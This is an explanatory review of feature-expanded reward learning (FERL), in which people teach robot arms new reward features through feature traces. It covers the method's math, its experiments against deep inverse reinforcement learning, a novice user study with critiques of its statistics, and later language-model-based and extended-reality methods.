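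The range matters because the Bradley-Terry probability depends on the difference between two values. If the range is unlimited, the network can keep lowering the ordering loss by increasing the differences, and the probability for a correctly ordered pair approaches 1. If values must stay between 0 and 1, no difference can exceed 1, so the probability can't rise above about 0.73 and the penalty for an ordered pair can't fall below about 0.31, however good the feature is.

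Bounding the feature's range also changes which shape has the lower ordering loss. On a trace of 31 states, a feature that falls evenly from 1 to 0 has an average penalty of 0.54 per pair. One that stays at 1 for the first 16 states and is 0 for the other 15 has an average of 0.50, so the loss is slightly lower for a sudden drop than for a steady decline. With a range of 0 to 30, the steady decline has a much lower average penalty, 0.03 compared with 0.34 for the sudden drop.

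The laptop feature the robot learned in the experiments resembled the gradual one the researchers had in mind. The traces contain only the order of the states, and many different curves from high to low fit the same order. Using a small network probably helped, because small networks tend to learn smooth functions.

### Traces that start or end partway

Some features make it awkward to start every trace at the maximum. Bobu and colleagues tested one called "between objects", which has a high value above either of two objects on a table, a lower value in the gap between them, and a value of zero further away. Someone might want to start a trace in the gap and move out sideways. Because the robot assumes by default that a trace starts at the maximum, it would learn that the value in the gap is as high as the value above the objects.

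The person can therefore attach a number to the start of a trace, the end, or both. In 2021 this was a rating from 0 to 10, and in 2022 a percentage of the feature's range. The equivalence loss then compares adjusted values:

- for a start, φ(s₀) + (1 − v₀) × range
- for an end, φ(sₙ) − vₙ × range

Here v₀ and vₙ are the person's percentages written as fractions, and the range is the difference between the network's highest and lowest values. The defaults, v₀ = 1 and vₙ = 0, leave the values unchanged. Suppose the feature runs from 0 to 1 and the person marks a start in the gap as 50%. If the network's value for that state is 0.5, the adjusted value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. This equals the value for starts directly above the objects, so the loss is at its minimum.

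Bobu and colleagues used several kinds of trace for this feature. Some started above an object and moved away in any direction. Others started above one object, moved towards the other and then turned off sideways, so the feature went from high through medium to low and no numbers were needed. Others started in the gap between the objects, with a marked value. They also suggest traces that run along the line between the objects, with the same value at both ends. These fit the method poorly, because the ordering loss still favours a steady fall in value, while the feature itself barely changes or dips and rises again. They acknowledge that their traces met the assumptions only approximately.

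These percentages bring back some of the scoring that traces were meant to avoid. But the person gives at most two numbers per trace, and only for features that need them.

### Returning to the push

The robot learns from the traces what the feature measures, but not how much it matters. It therefore adds the feature with a weight of zero, which leaves its reward function and preferred path unchanged, and then learns the weight from the original push.

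As with any other push, the robot compares the feature totals of the planned and corrected paths and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which should now be the newly taught feature. In the earlier example, this update raised the laptop weight from 0 to 2.8.

The push also determines whether the robot should seek or avoid the feature. A trace only has to run from more of the feature to less, so a person could also teach "closeness to the window" and then push the arm towards the window. The push would raise the feature's total and make its weight negative. Because features count as costs, the robot would then start to prefer paths near the window.

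This step also requires the feature to be normalized. Suppose the laptop feature ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The same push would change its total by −2.8 instead of −1.4, and the weight would rise to 5.6 instead of 2.8. The path over the laptop would have a total of 4 instead of 2, so its penalty would be 22.4 instead of 5.6. Doubling the feature's scale would make its influence four times as large. The robot also compares the changes in different features to decide which weight to update, and that comparison makes sense only if their scales are similar.

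### Teaching every feature from scratch

In 2022, Bobu and colleagues added a version for a robot that has no features at all. A designer might use it before the robot leaves the factory, or an owner might reset the robot and set it up for their own home. The person picks a feature and gives traces for it, and the robot trains a network on those traces. They repeat this for each feature. The person then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task, and the robot learns the weights from these.

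It does so by maximum entropy IRL, which uses the Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1. The robot plans a path between the same start and goal as each demonstration, and compares the average feature totals of the two sets of paths:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α(average Φ of demonstrations − average Φ of planned paths)

This update has the same form as the one after a push. If the demonstrations stay further from the laptop than the robot's own paths do, the weight on the laptop feature rises and the robot's next paths stay further from the laptop. The researchers repeated this update 50 times. The learned features would also work with other kinds of feedback, such as people saying which of two paths they prefer.

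Learning features and weights separately makes each problem easier. A demonstration mixes everything the person cares about into one path, which mostly passes through good states. With traces, the person isolates one aspect of the task at a time and deliberately includes bad states, such as a cup right over the keyboard.

The drawback is that the person has to think of every relevant feature in advance, as designers do with a fixed list. Bobu and colleagues recognize that people will forget some. A robot that starts with taught features can still use the online version later, when a push shows that a feature is missing.

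### What the method requires of the person

FERL assumes that people know what they were correcting. Bobu and colleagues consider this fair because the robot asks for traces just after someone corrects it. But people can know that a movement bothers them without being able to rank positions from worse to better. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which may be too abstract for people to know how to teach. They suggest combining traces with other kinds of structured input, but don't work out how.

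The person must also be able to move the robot through the feature's whole range, including the states they want it to avoid. The traces for tilt start with the cup upside down, so the cup should be empty. Ngui and colleagues collect traces in extended reality, where people move a virtual robot that can't damage anything.

Other features are hard to show by moving an arm. Bobu and colleagues mention slowing down near objects, where it is less obvious how to give a varied set of traces. Their network could not have learned this feature anyway, because its input included positions and orientations but not speeds. Some preferences concern where two objects stand relative to each other, which may not change when only the robot moves, so Ngui and colleagues also let people make traces by moving the objects.

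FERL works best when the feature changes gradually. The feature for a hard constraint, such as "never enter this zone", has one value everywhere inside the zone and another everywhere outside it. The definition of a trace allows states to have equal values, but the ordering loss still favours a fall between any two states and doesn't specify where along the trace the sudden drop should come. The person could give many very short traces across the edge of the zone, but Bobu and colleagues expect people to find teaching constraints cumbersome.

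Ngui and colleagues introduced "no preference" traces, which might help here. The loss pushes all states along such a trace toward the same value. To teach that the laptop matters only when the cup is open, they gave ordinary traces with an open cup and the same number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. Someone teaching a forbidden zone could perhaps use "no preference" traces to show that the value is constant inside the zone and constant outside it, though Ngui and colleagues did not test this. The cup example also requires a network input for whether the lid is on, which the original FERL lacks.

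To reduce the work of choosing good traces, Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the robot pick the starting states. It would train several networks on the traces it already has and look for states where the networks' outputs differ. If all the traces so far moved left from the laptop, for example, the outputs would probably be similar on the left and differ on the right, so the robot would ask for a trace that starts there.

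If the robot picks a starting state because it is uncertain about it, the person might have to state how strong the feature is there, since it may not be at its maximum. Letting the robot pick would help people who know the feature but don't know which traces would be most useful. It would help less with comfort, because someone who can't tell which positions are more comfortable can't show them in order from any starting point.

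## Do feature traces need less human input than full demonstrations?

To teach with feature traces, a person has to know which feature is missing. With demonstrations, they can show the whole task, and the robot works out which features would explain it. Researchers were building methods that learn features from demonstrations more than a decade before FERL, and Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with one of them. When an expert taught the robot, FERL learned a more accurate reward from fewer recorded states. But they didn't measure how much of the person's time each method took, and the method they compared FERL with dates from 2016.

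### Finding features in demonstrations

Early methods built new features from simpler ones that a designer had written. In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues trained regression trees, which sort cases through a series of threshold tests, to tell an expert's paths from other paths. The algorithm in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) joins simple features with a logical "and", so it could build "near the laptop with the cup open" from "near the laptop" and "cup open". Choi and Kim (2013) used Bayesian inference to learn such combinations and the reward at the same time.

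These methods can only recombine features the designer supplied. A robot with features for height and tilt could build "high and tilted" but not "over the laptop". Some newer methods generate the component features automatically. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with polynomials in the state variables and uses the demonstrations to select among them. The squared distance between cup and laptop is one such polynomial, so the candidates could at least include something close to the missing feature. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also builds the reward from a few nonlinear functions of the state, without hand-written components.

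Deep IRL does without a list of features. Wulfmeier and colleagues in 2015 and Finn and colleagues in 2016 used neural networks to compute the reward, because, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the earlier methods could not handle problems with many state variables. Bobu and colleagues trained their network with the maximum entropy method described earlier, except that each step changes the network's parameters, ω, instead of feature weights. It moves them in the direction

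average ∇R_ω(demonstrations) − average ∇R_ω(planned paths)

Here R_ω is the network's total reward for a path, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to ω. Each step raises the reward of the demonstrated paths and lowers the reward of the robot's own paths, until the robot's paths resemble the demonstrations.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the laptop stays in the middle of the desk and its owner always steers the cup around it on the window side. The network could learn to penalize being near the laptop, in the middle of the desk or far from the window. Any of these rewards could make the demonstrated path the best one, and the difference between them would not show until someone moved the laptop.

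*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the maximum entropy approach, which deals with part of this problem. Many ways of choosing paths could match the demonstrated feature totals, and the approach picks the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about the person. But it takes the features as given. In deep IRL the network has to construct them, and the maximum entropy principle does not favour "near the laptop" over "in the middle of the desk".

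More demonstrations on the same desk may not help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited, error-free feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible. Feedback reveals a feature's weight only if the available paths differ in that feature. If every path across a narrow desk passes the laptop at the same distance, no demonstration there can show how much that distance matters. The proof assumes the robot already knows the features, so a robot that also has to find them faces at least as much ambiguity.

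Feature traces reduce the ambiguity, partly because they include the bad states that demonstrations mostly avoid. They also order the individual states along a path, while a demonstration gives information only about the path's total reward. But traces can leave some ambiguity. If the laptop never moves from the middle of the desk during teaching, "near the laptop" and "in the middle of the desk" put the states in the same order.

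### How good are the features an expert teaches?

Bobu and colleagues first tested the features in isolation. Someone who knew the algorithm taught six of them to a seven-joint JACO arm. Four were height above the table, tilt of the cup, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. The fifth was also closeness to the laptop, but with the laptop somewhere it had never been during the teaching. The sixth was "between objects", the feature from the previous section that has a high value over two objects and a somewhat lower value in the gap between them.

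The researchers had written a formula for each feature, so they could check what the robot learned. The laptop feature, for instance, was

φ(s) = max(0.3 − d, 0)

where d is the horizontal distance in metres from the robot's hand to the laptop. They compared the learned and true values at 10,000 states drawn at random from everywhere the arm could reach, including many far from any trace. They then divided the mean squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means that the robot had learned nothing. For each number of traces, they repeated the training ten times with different random selections from a pool of 20 traces, or 40 for the moved laptop and "between objects".

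Four traces were enough to teach the table and laptop features well. Across all six features, the error with the most traces was far below that of an untrained network (F(1,113) = 372.0, p < 0.0001). The error generally fell as the number of traces grew (F(8,526) = 21.1, p < 0.0001), and which traces were used mattered less than how many (F(8,45) = 3.1, p = 0.0072).

"Between objects" needed more traces. With ten, the network learned the feature's general shape but not its details. It did learn the details when the researchers gave it only the nine coordinates that mattered, those of the hand and the two objects, instead of all 27. So the number of traces a feature needs depends partly on how much irrelevant information the network receives. The researchers had already simplified the task by training each feature on either positions or the hand's orientation, because training on both together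 increased the error for every feature.

An untrained network is also a weak baseline. The laptop feature is zero everywhere more than 30 cm from the laptop, so a function that always returned zero would be exactly right over much of the workspace. The maps of the learned values are better evidence, because they show a peak over the laptop and a decline around it. In 2026 experiments, a separate team, Ngui and colleagues, reproduced this result by training FERL on traces they made themselves by moving the robot, and it learned to avoid the laptop. This too is a result with expert teachers.

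### When one feature is missing

A learned feature is useful only if it leads to a good reward. To test whether it does, Bobu and colleagues gave the robot two features and left out a third. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop in one task, height above the table in another and closeness to a person in the third. The true reward gave cup tilt a weight of 0 and the other two features weights of 10, so the robot also had to learn that tilt didn't matter. FERL learned the missing feature from traces and the weights from pushes.

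Deep IRL learned from demonstrations, using a network with two layers of 128 units. To help give it a fair chance, Bobu and colleagues supplied the two known features to its last layer, so it didn't have to learn them again. For each task they recorded 20 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, some focused on the missing feature, some on the known one and some on both. They had also tried a simpler alternative, a weighted sum of up to ten random features, but dropped it because deep IRL did better.

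Each method then received between one and ten traces or demonstrations. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it can leave the best path unchanged, so the researchers rescaled every learned reward to range from 0 to 1 before measuring its error on the 10,000 test states.

FERL's reward was closer to the true one than deep IRL's at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, whereas deep IRL's showed no such trend with more demonstrations. We can't tell how many demonstrations would be as useful as one trace, because the experiment stopped at ten demonstrations and deep IRL had not matched FERL by then.

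The quality of deep IRL's reward also varied more depending on which demonstrations it received (F(1,4) = 12.1, p = 0.0254). This test compares only six values, one for each method on each task. The experiment probably understates the variation for both methods, because two random selections of ten from a pool of 20 share five on average.

A robot can have an inaccurate reward and still choose good paths, so Bobu and colleagues also tested the robot's behaviour. They trained each method on ten traces or demonstrations, had the robot plan paths between 100 random start-goal pairs, and scored the paths with the true reward. FERL's paths scored better (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). FERL's reward also made a set of ideal paths more probable under the Boltzmann model.

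The p-value for behaviour looks stronger than it should. The degrees of freedom match 600 paths, 100 for each method on each task, but these apparently came from only six trained rewards. With so many paths, the test can give strong evidence that those six rewards differ, but much weaker evidence that FERL would do better again with ten new traces and ten new demonstrations.

### When the robot starts with no features

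The other experiment used the version of FERL in which a person teaches every feature from scratch. The true reward depended on height above the table in the easiest task, on height and the laptop in the next, and on height, the laptop and closeness to a person in the hardest. All the features in a task counted equally. Deep IRL now received only the 27 positions, with no known features.

The table shows the most data each method received in the two experiments. The state counts are estimates based on the average lengths in the 2022 paper, which are 31 states for a trace and 61 or 64 for a demonstration. The estimates leave out the pushes.

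| Features to learn | FERL | Deep IRL | States for FERL | States for deep IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing, two known | 10 traces and pushes | 10 demonstrations | 310 | 610 |
| One, from scratch | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | 374 | 640 |
| Two, from scratch | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | 748 | 1,280 |
| Three, from scratch | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | 1,122 | 1,920 |

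FERL again had the lower error overall (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001). With enough demonstrations, deep IRL also learned a good reward in the easiest task, where it only had to learn that lower is better. In the other two tasks, it found roughly where the laptop and the person were but didn't learn how to trade the features off against each other.

The results for behaviour were weaker. Across the three tasks, the robot's paths were not significantly better with FERL. Bobu and colleagues suspected that the easiest task was responsible, so they repeated the test without it and found a significant difference (F(1,397) = 5.75). They report p = 0.0097, but that F value corresponds to about p = 0.017. They had some reason to drop the easiest task, because they had designed it as one that deep IRL should be able to solve, but choosing which tasks to keep after seeing a result makes a significant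 finding more likely. A p-value near 0.02 from a second test, apparently based on four trained rewards, is weak evidence that the robot behaves better with FERL.

The two measures probably disagree because they cover different states. The error averages over every state the arm can reach, including positions right above the laptop that no sensible path would visit. This favours FERL, because traces cover those positions and demonstrations mostly avoid them. But the robot only needs enough information to plan paths that avoid them. The extra accuracy would matter more if the robot had to start above the laptop, or had to choose between passing close to the laptop and passing close to the person.

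FERL needed only one to three demonstrations in these tasks because the traces had already taught it the features. Work by Larian and colleagues (2026) suggests that a few demonstrations are a good way to learn the weights once the features are known. In a small grid world with known features, they compared what a robot could learn from five pieces of one kind of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed down the weights more than comparisons between two paths, corrections or emergency stops did, because one demonstration ranks a path above all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best.

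### Did FERL really need less from the person?

Bobu and colleagues matched the two methods by the number of recorded states and made sure that deep IRL had more. If the robot recorded both at the same rate, the expert spent about half as long moving the arm for ten traces as for ten demonstrations. FERL needed slightly more separate movements than deep IRL in the tasks that started from scratch (11, 22 and 33 against 10, 20 and 30). Each movement also takes thought and setup time, which the researchers did not measure.

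Even the count of states is uncertain. In the 2021 paper, Bobu and colleagues report an average trace length of 39 states, but the 2022 paper gives 31 for what appears to be the same experiment, with identical test results. At 39 states each, ten traces would come to 390 states instead of 310. That is still well below the 610 for deep IRL, so FERL used less data either way.

Traces and demonstrations both have drawbacks that a count of states would not show. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) notes that giving traces on a real robot requires the person to put it into undesirable or unsafe positions. To give a demonstration, the person has to carry out the whole task well while balancing everything they care about.

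The expert also gave FERL the number of features and said which feature each trace was for, information that deep IRL never received. The true reward was a weighted sum of exactly those features, the form FERL assumes. The expert had focused some of the demonstrations on a single feature too, but deep IRL received them all without labels, as examples of the same reward. So the experiments show that it helps to tell the robot which feature each movement is about, but not that the movement has to be a feature trace.

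The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. Bobu and colleagues considered deep maximum entropy IRL the best available method that needed no hand-written features. But adversarial IRL, designed to learn rewards that still work when the environment changes, had existed since 2017. The researchers also did little tuning of either method they compared.

### Newer ways to learn from demonstrations

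*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the robot some of the information that deep IRL lacked by pairing each demonstration with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model uses the instruction to mark which of the 19 numbers in the state are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalizes the network if its reward changes. A network that had learned "far from the person" from a demonstration about the laptop would incur this penalty whenever the noise changed the person's position.

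In simulation, Masked IRL learned well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. A network given the same instructions without the masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform comparably. However, Masked IRL first trains one network on many preferences, and only then adapts it to new ones. In the main experiment, it trained on 40 preferences with up to ten demonstrations each. Someone who wants to teach a new robot a single preference about a laptop would benefit from that training only if the manufacturer had already done it.

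A language model can also propose the features themselves. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, show a model a demonstration and the robot's current best path, and ask which feature explains the difference. The model names one and writes code to compute it, and ordinary IRL then sets the weights. The process repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration. *ELEMENTAL* (2024) similarly gets its features from a model that handles images and text, and learns the weights from demonstrations.

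Peng and colleagues tested their method on a simulated JACO arm carrying coffee, with features much like those in the FERL experiments. They scored the robot's paths from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. When they moved the laptop after the teaching, their method scored 0.93. Learning directly from the full state scored 0.38, the same as choosing a path at random. A language model that wrote the whole reward without seeing a demonstration scored 0.61, so the demonstrations helped. But when the researchers moved the person instead, their method and the language model both scored 0.53, so the demonstrations did not help with every feature.

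The poor result for learning from the full state fits what Bobu and colleagues found with deep IRL, but it exaggerates the problem because the state in this experiment had 97 numbers, many of them redundant. Bobu and colleagues had rejected a state that size even for feature traces because their networks kept picking up accidental patterns in it. Peng and colleagues also used the true features to decide when the robot's path was close enough to the demonstration, but a robot in someone's home would have to ask its owner.

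In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the entire reward as program code. It used eight expert trajectories per task in a simulated grid world. On each of 20 tasks, an agent trained with this code succeeded at least as often as one trained on 2,000 trajectories with GAIL, an imitation method from 2016. With eight trajectories, GAIL failed almost completely on most tasks. A neural network needs many examples because it can represent almost any function. A language model can work from fewer because it tends to write short programs about things people have names for, such as doors and balls.

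These results weaken the case for traces when a few words can identify the feature. However, none of the four language-based methods was tested against feature traces, and their results can't be compared directly with FERL's because the tasks and measures differ. Ngui and colleagues compared their methods only with FERL. A language model could probably name the laptop and write a function for the distance to it, but it would still have to guess how much distance the owner wants. A trace shows that distance by where it ends. The oval zone around a person is also easier to trace than to describe.

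A fair test would also have to measure how much effort people put in. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this for a different kind of feedback. People were asked which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features explained their choice. A reward model trained on both answers needed fewer comparisons to become accurate, and the extra questions did not significantly increase the effort people reported. A similar study of feature traces would give people equal time to teach a feature, either with traces or with demonstrations and a spoken explanation, and then compare how the robot behaved.

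## Can people who did not design the system teach it new features?

The expert in those experiments knew how the algorithm uses each trace, which an ordinary user would not. In 2021, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people new to FERL to teach three features to a simulated arm. After ten minutes of guided practice, the features they taught came much closer to the researchers' formulas than an untrained network did. When the robot lacked only one feature, FERL beat deep IRL using a novice's version of that feature. When novices had taught all the features, FERL had no reliable advantage.

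### Ten minutes of practice, then thirty traces

The participants came from the campus community. Eleven were men, and all were aged 18 to 30 and had a technical background, so the researchers caution against applying the results to people in general. Because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real robot, participants dragged a simulated JACO arm with a cursor and used on-screen buttons to record, save or discard each trace.

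The participants had a lot of help first, including an instruction video and a manual, with examples of traces that teach a feature well and badly. In the practice phase, the researchers explained a simple feature, closeness to a person within a circle of 30 cm, and displayed its values at 10,000 positions in 3D. Participants gave ten traces for it and saw what the network had learned. The researchers then told each person what they had done well and how they could improve, and offered a second try, which all 12 declined.

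Each participant then gave ten traces for each of three features from the expert experiments: height above the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person, using an oval zone. This last feature differed from the practice feature mainly in the shape of the zone, so participants had partly rehearsed it. They got no feedback until they had taught all three.

### Did they teach as well as an expert?

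The researchers also gave 20 traces per feature in the same simulator and drew 12 sets of ten from them. They used these sets to produce 12 expert versions of each feature, which they compared with the 12 from participants and 12 untrained networks. As before, they measured the mean squared error across 10,000 states.

The errors differed strongly between the three groups (F(2,103) = 132.8, p < 0.0001). The untrained networks did significantly worse than both the novices and the expert (p < 0.0001 for each). The novices' errors were much closer to the expert's than to the untrained networks', and did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.0964).

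This result doesn't show that novices teach as well as experts. If they did, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one study in ten, so the result is weak evidence of a gap. A study this small could also easily miss a real one. A plain comparison of 12 novices with 12 experts would have an 80% chance of detecting only a large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations or more. To show that the two groups are practically equal, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how big a gap is negligible, and then show that the true gap is very probably smaller. Bobu and colleagues expected some loss of quality and say that the novices' features may not be as good.

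The study also had less independent data than the test suggests. The test's degrees of freedom match 108 separate features, 36 from each group. But each participant taught three of them, and someone who tends to stop too early probably does so in all three. The 12 expert sets for each feature also overlap, because they all come from one pool of 20 traces.

### What participants thought of the teaching

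Participants rated their experience on seven-point scales, once after giving all their traces and again after seeing what the robot had learned. On the whole, they found it easy to think of traces, believed they understood how the traces shaped the feature, and thought they had taught well. There was weaker evidence that they found the teaching quick, effortless and free of stress. Seeing the results tended to make them more confident, and they generally agreed that the robot had learned the right feature. The researchers note that people in a study may tend to answer positively.

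The complaints were about the interface. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but had trouble producing them with a mouse. One wrote, "With manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier."

Some participants did better than average on all three features. Before seeing any results, these people were more certain than the others that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). They were also more likely to think they had succeeded (p = 0.0203) and found the teaching easier (p = 0.0202). The researchers ran this comparison for every question, and only the first result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. With 12 participants, the group of better teachers must also have been small. If the pattern is real, though, a robot could get useful information by asking people how sure they are about their teaching.

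### Do novice features lead to better rewards?

The researchers next used the novices' features in the three earlier tasks where the robot lacked one feature. Each reward combined one novice's feature with the exact features the robot already had. An expert's pushes set the weights, because correcting the arm in the simulator would have been very difficult. Deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot, which gave it better data than FERL had.

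FERL's rewards were still closer to the true ones (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). This supports the idea that a rough feature is better than none. However, the researchers measured only the reward's error across all the states the arm can reach, a measure that tends to favour traces. They did not test whether the robot chose better paths with the novices' features.

In 2022, Bobu and colleagues used the same features to build rewards from scratch. They kept the same tasks, which needed one, two or three features, and used an expert's demonstrations to set the weights. This time, FERL and deep IRL did not differ significantly. They concluded that the novices' features were too noisy to give a reliable advantage once the robot had to combine them.

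Errors in the features that novices teach could add up in the reward. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, a novice's version is typically off by 0.2, and the robot correctly weights all features equally. A reward made of one exact feature and one novice feature runs from 0 to 2 and is off by 0.2. The researchers rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the error, which turns 0.2 into 0.1 and gives a squared error of 0.01. If a novice taught both features, the reward includes both errors, which partly cancel if they are unrelated but not if they always go in the same direction.

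| Features in the reward | Squared error if errors are unrelated | Squared error if errors go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| One exact, one from a novice | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One from a novice | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Two from a novice | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Three from a novice | 0.013 | 0.040 |

In this example, the error is smallest when half of the reward comes from an exact feature. Adding more novice features helps only to the extent that their errors cancel, which may not happen when one person teaches them all with the same interface. Someone who misjudges depth on a flat screen and ends every trace too late would make the zones around both the laptop and the person too wide.

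The weights can also be wrong. When one feature is missing, the push changes only that feature's weight. When the robot starts from scratch, it works out all the weights by comparing feature totals, and each total includes the errors in the feature a novice taught. For example, if the laptop feature partly measures height, a demonstration that stays low will have a low laptop total even if it passes over the laptop, and the robot will raise the laptop weight for the wrong reason.

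Deep IRL also lacked exact features in these tasks, so their absence can't be the whole explanation. The task that depends only on height is probably another factor. Deep IRL can learn that task well from enough expert demonstrations, so FERL had little room to improve on deep IRL there and could do worse if a novice taught height badly. Bobu and colleagues report only the test across all three tasks, so it is unclear whether the novices' features helped in the two harder ones.

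The researchers put much of the blame on the simulator, because 3D distances are hard to judge on a flat screen, and they expected clearer benefits with a real arm. The participants' complaints support this explanation, but the expert traces came from the same simulator, and the sets of those traces that the researchers used produced features about as accurate as those taught on the real robot. So good teaching was possible with the interface, though it may have been a bigger obstacle for people with only ten minutes of practice.

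### What the participants did not have to do

The researchers told participants which features to teach. At home, the owner would have to work out which feature had prompted their push. FERL relies on people being able to do this, which Bobu and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. It may be difficult, since people in the study by Merker and colleagues often misjudged which feature was the problem after watching the robot's path. But those people were diagnosing a robot's mistake, whereas someone who has just pushed the arm presumably had a reason for doing so.

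In another respect, the test was harder than real use. Participants had to reproduce the researchers' idea of a safe distance, whereas an owner who wants the coffee 40 cm from the laptop can end each trace at 40 cm. Any departure from the researchers' distance counted as an error, so some of the measured error may reflect participants' own preferences. In the tests of *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, even the researchers' own traces produced a wider zone around a person than their formula specified. They suggested this was because people want the robot to stay further away.

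The novices only taught the robot new features. An expert did the rest, including giving the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights. A clumsy push could give even a well-taught feature the wrong weight. The study therefore shows that novices can carry out one step of the method with guidance, but not that they can use the whole method.

### Later studies

Since then, researchers have done more to improve the interface for feature traces than to test it on new kinds of teachers. In the 2024 extended reality system, a person wearing a headset moves a virtual arm by hand. For each of the three features, its developers gave 20 traces in the headset and 20 on a real UR5e arm. The headset and the real arm produced about equally accurate features for height and closeness to a person. For the laptop feature, the average error was lower with the headset, which displayed a translucent column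 above the laptop. On the real arm, it was hard to judge whether a hand held high up was directly over the laptop. So a real arm may not solve every problem the participants had with the mouse, and a simple visual guide could help beginners.

However, all those traces came from the developers, who planned to run a study with non-experts later. In October 2026, Ngui and colleagues again used traces they had made themselves. They still plan a user study to find out when people prefer correcting the robot to moving the objects around it.

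Some evidence suggests that people learn to guide a real arm faster than to control one remotely. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students of computer science or engineering practised a task until they felt ready to record demonstrations. They needed less practice when they guided the arm by hand than when they steered it with a virtual reality controller or a 3D mouse (p = 0.038). This fits what the FERL participants expected, but half of these students considered themselves experts in training robots, and all of them were giving full demonstrations.

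There are few measurements of how long people take to teach a robot with feature traces. In a study by Merker and colleagues, participants took about 15 to 17 seconds on average to guide a real arm through one demonstration. At that pace, thirty movements would take about eight minutes. Traces tend to be shorter than demonstrations, so the movements might take less time, but people also need time to think and reposition the arm. This estimate also excludes the ten minutes of practice.

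*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) reports an in-person study of a similar kind of teaching that lets people express their own preferences. The robot already has a feature, such as distance from the stove, and learns how the situation should change it. For example, the distance may matter only when the stove is hot. The robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it respects the feature better. The person can also answer that there is no difference, which teaches the robot that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off.

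As with traces, each answer concerns one feature and gives an order instead of a score. The robot learns from the answers with the same Bradley-Terry model. People don't have to move an arm, but each question yields only one comparison, while a trace yields hundreds. In simulation, the method needed about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as methods that learn the effects of context indirectly.

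The 12 participants taught the robot their own preferences instead of ones the researchers had chosen. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that these preferences differed from person to person, and they conclude that people can teach them effectively. This partly answers whether people can teach a robot what they want. But it doesn't show that they can identify a missing feature, because the robot already had the basic features and asked about them by name.

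Participants in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) had to work out for themselves what the robot was getting wrong, then explained it by typing instead of moving a robot arm. Five of them had little or no experience with robots.

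## When does the robot learn the wrong feature, and can it notice?

A robot can learn the wrong feature even from careful traces. When someone guides a cup away from a laptop, the cup also moves away from the plate beside it, and the robot's elbow unfolds. If the distance from the plate or the elbow angle changes steadily along every trace, the network can fit the traces using that quantity instead of the distance from the laptop. The mistake won't show up in the training losses, because they depend only on the values the network gives to states on the traces. Two features that agree on those states have the same losses, even if they differ elsewhere.

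### More inputs, more coincidences

Bobu and colleagues had this problem when choosing the inputs for FERL. Seven joint angles and the coordinates of two objects describe the scene completely, and a network could in principle work out everything else from them. But the network learned much better when they also supplied the position and orientation of every joint. This produced the 97 numbers mentioned earlier, which contained accidental patterns, so they cut the inputs to 36 numbers, 27 for positions and nine for the hand's orientation.

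Even 36 inputs raised the error. It rose slightly for four of the six test features, but a lot for closeness to a person and for the laptop in a new place. Extra inputs also caused the problem with "between objects" described earlier.

Bobu and colleagues also tried letting the robot choose its inputs. It trained one network on positions and another on orientation, using half of the traces, and kept whichever set gave the lower loss on the other half. This picked the right set in about 85% of experiments. The method repaired the two badly affected features but made the results less consistent, because a wrong choice left the network without the information it needed. The researchers suggest that the robot could instead ask the person which set matters. They also mention invariant risk minimization, a technique from causal learning that looks for patterns that hold across several environments.

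Testing on held-out traces can expose a coincidence only if the coincidence varies between traces. If the plate stood next to the laptop in every trace, including the held-out ones, a network that had learned "near the plate" would do as well on the test as one that had learned "near the laptop".

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues break such coincidences by having the person change the scene. In their method, Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces (FERRET), the robot repeats a fixed motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. For example, the arm might keep crossing the middle of the desk while the person slides the laptop out of its way. The arm's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so none of them can explain the edit.

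Sliding a real laptop under a moving arm would be awkward and possibly dangerous, so people make the edits in extended reality. The interface builds on the one in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*. A person wearing a headset can drag a sphere attached to the robot's hand, and software calculates the joint angles. They can also grab one segment of the arm and turn its joint. The real UR5e arm in that study did not allow this because it responded only to forces on the hand. For FERRET, people can also change an object's properties, for example by swapping a full cup for an empty one.

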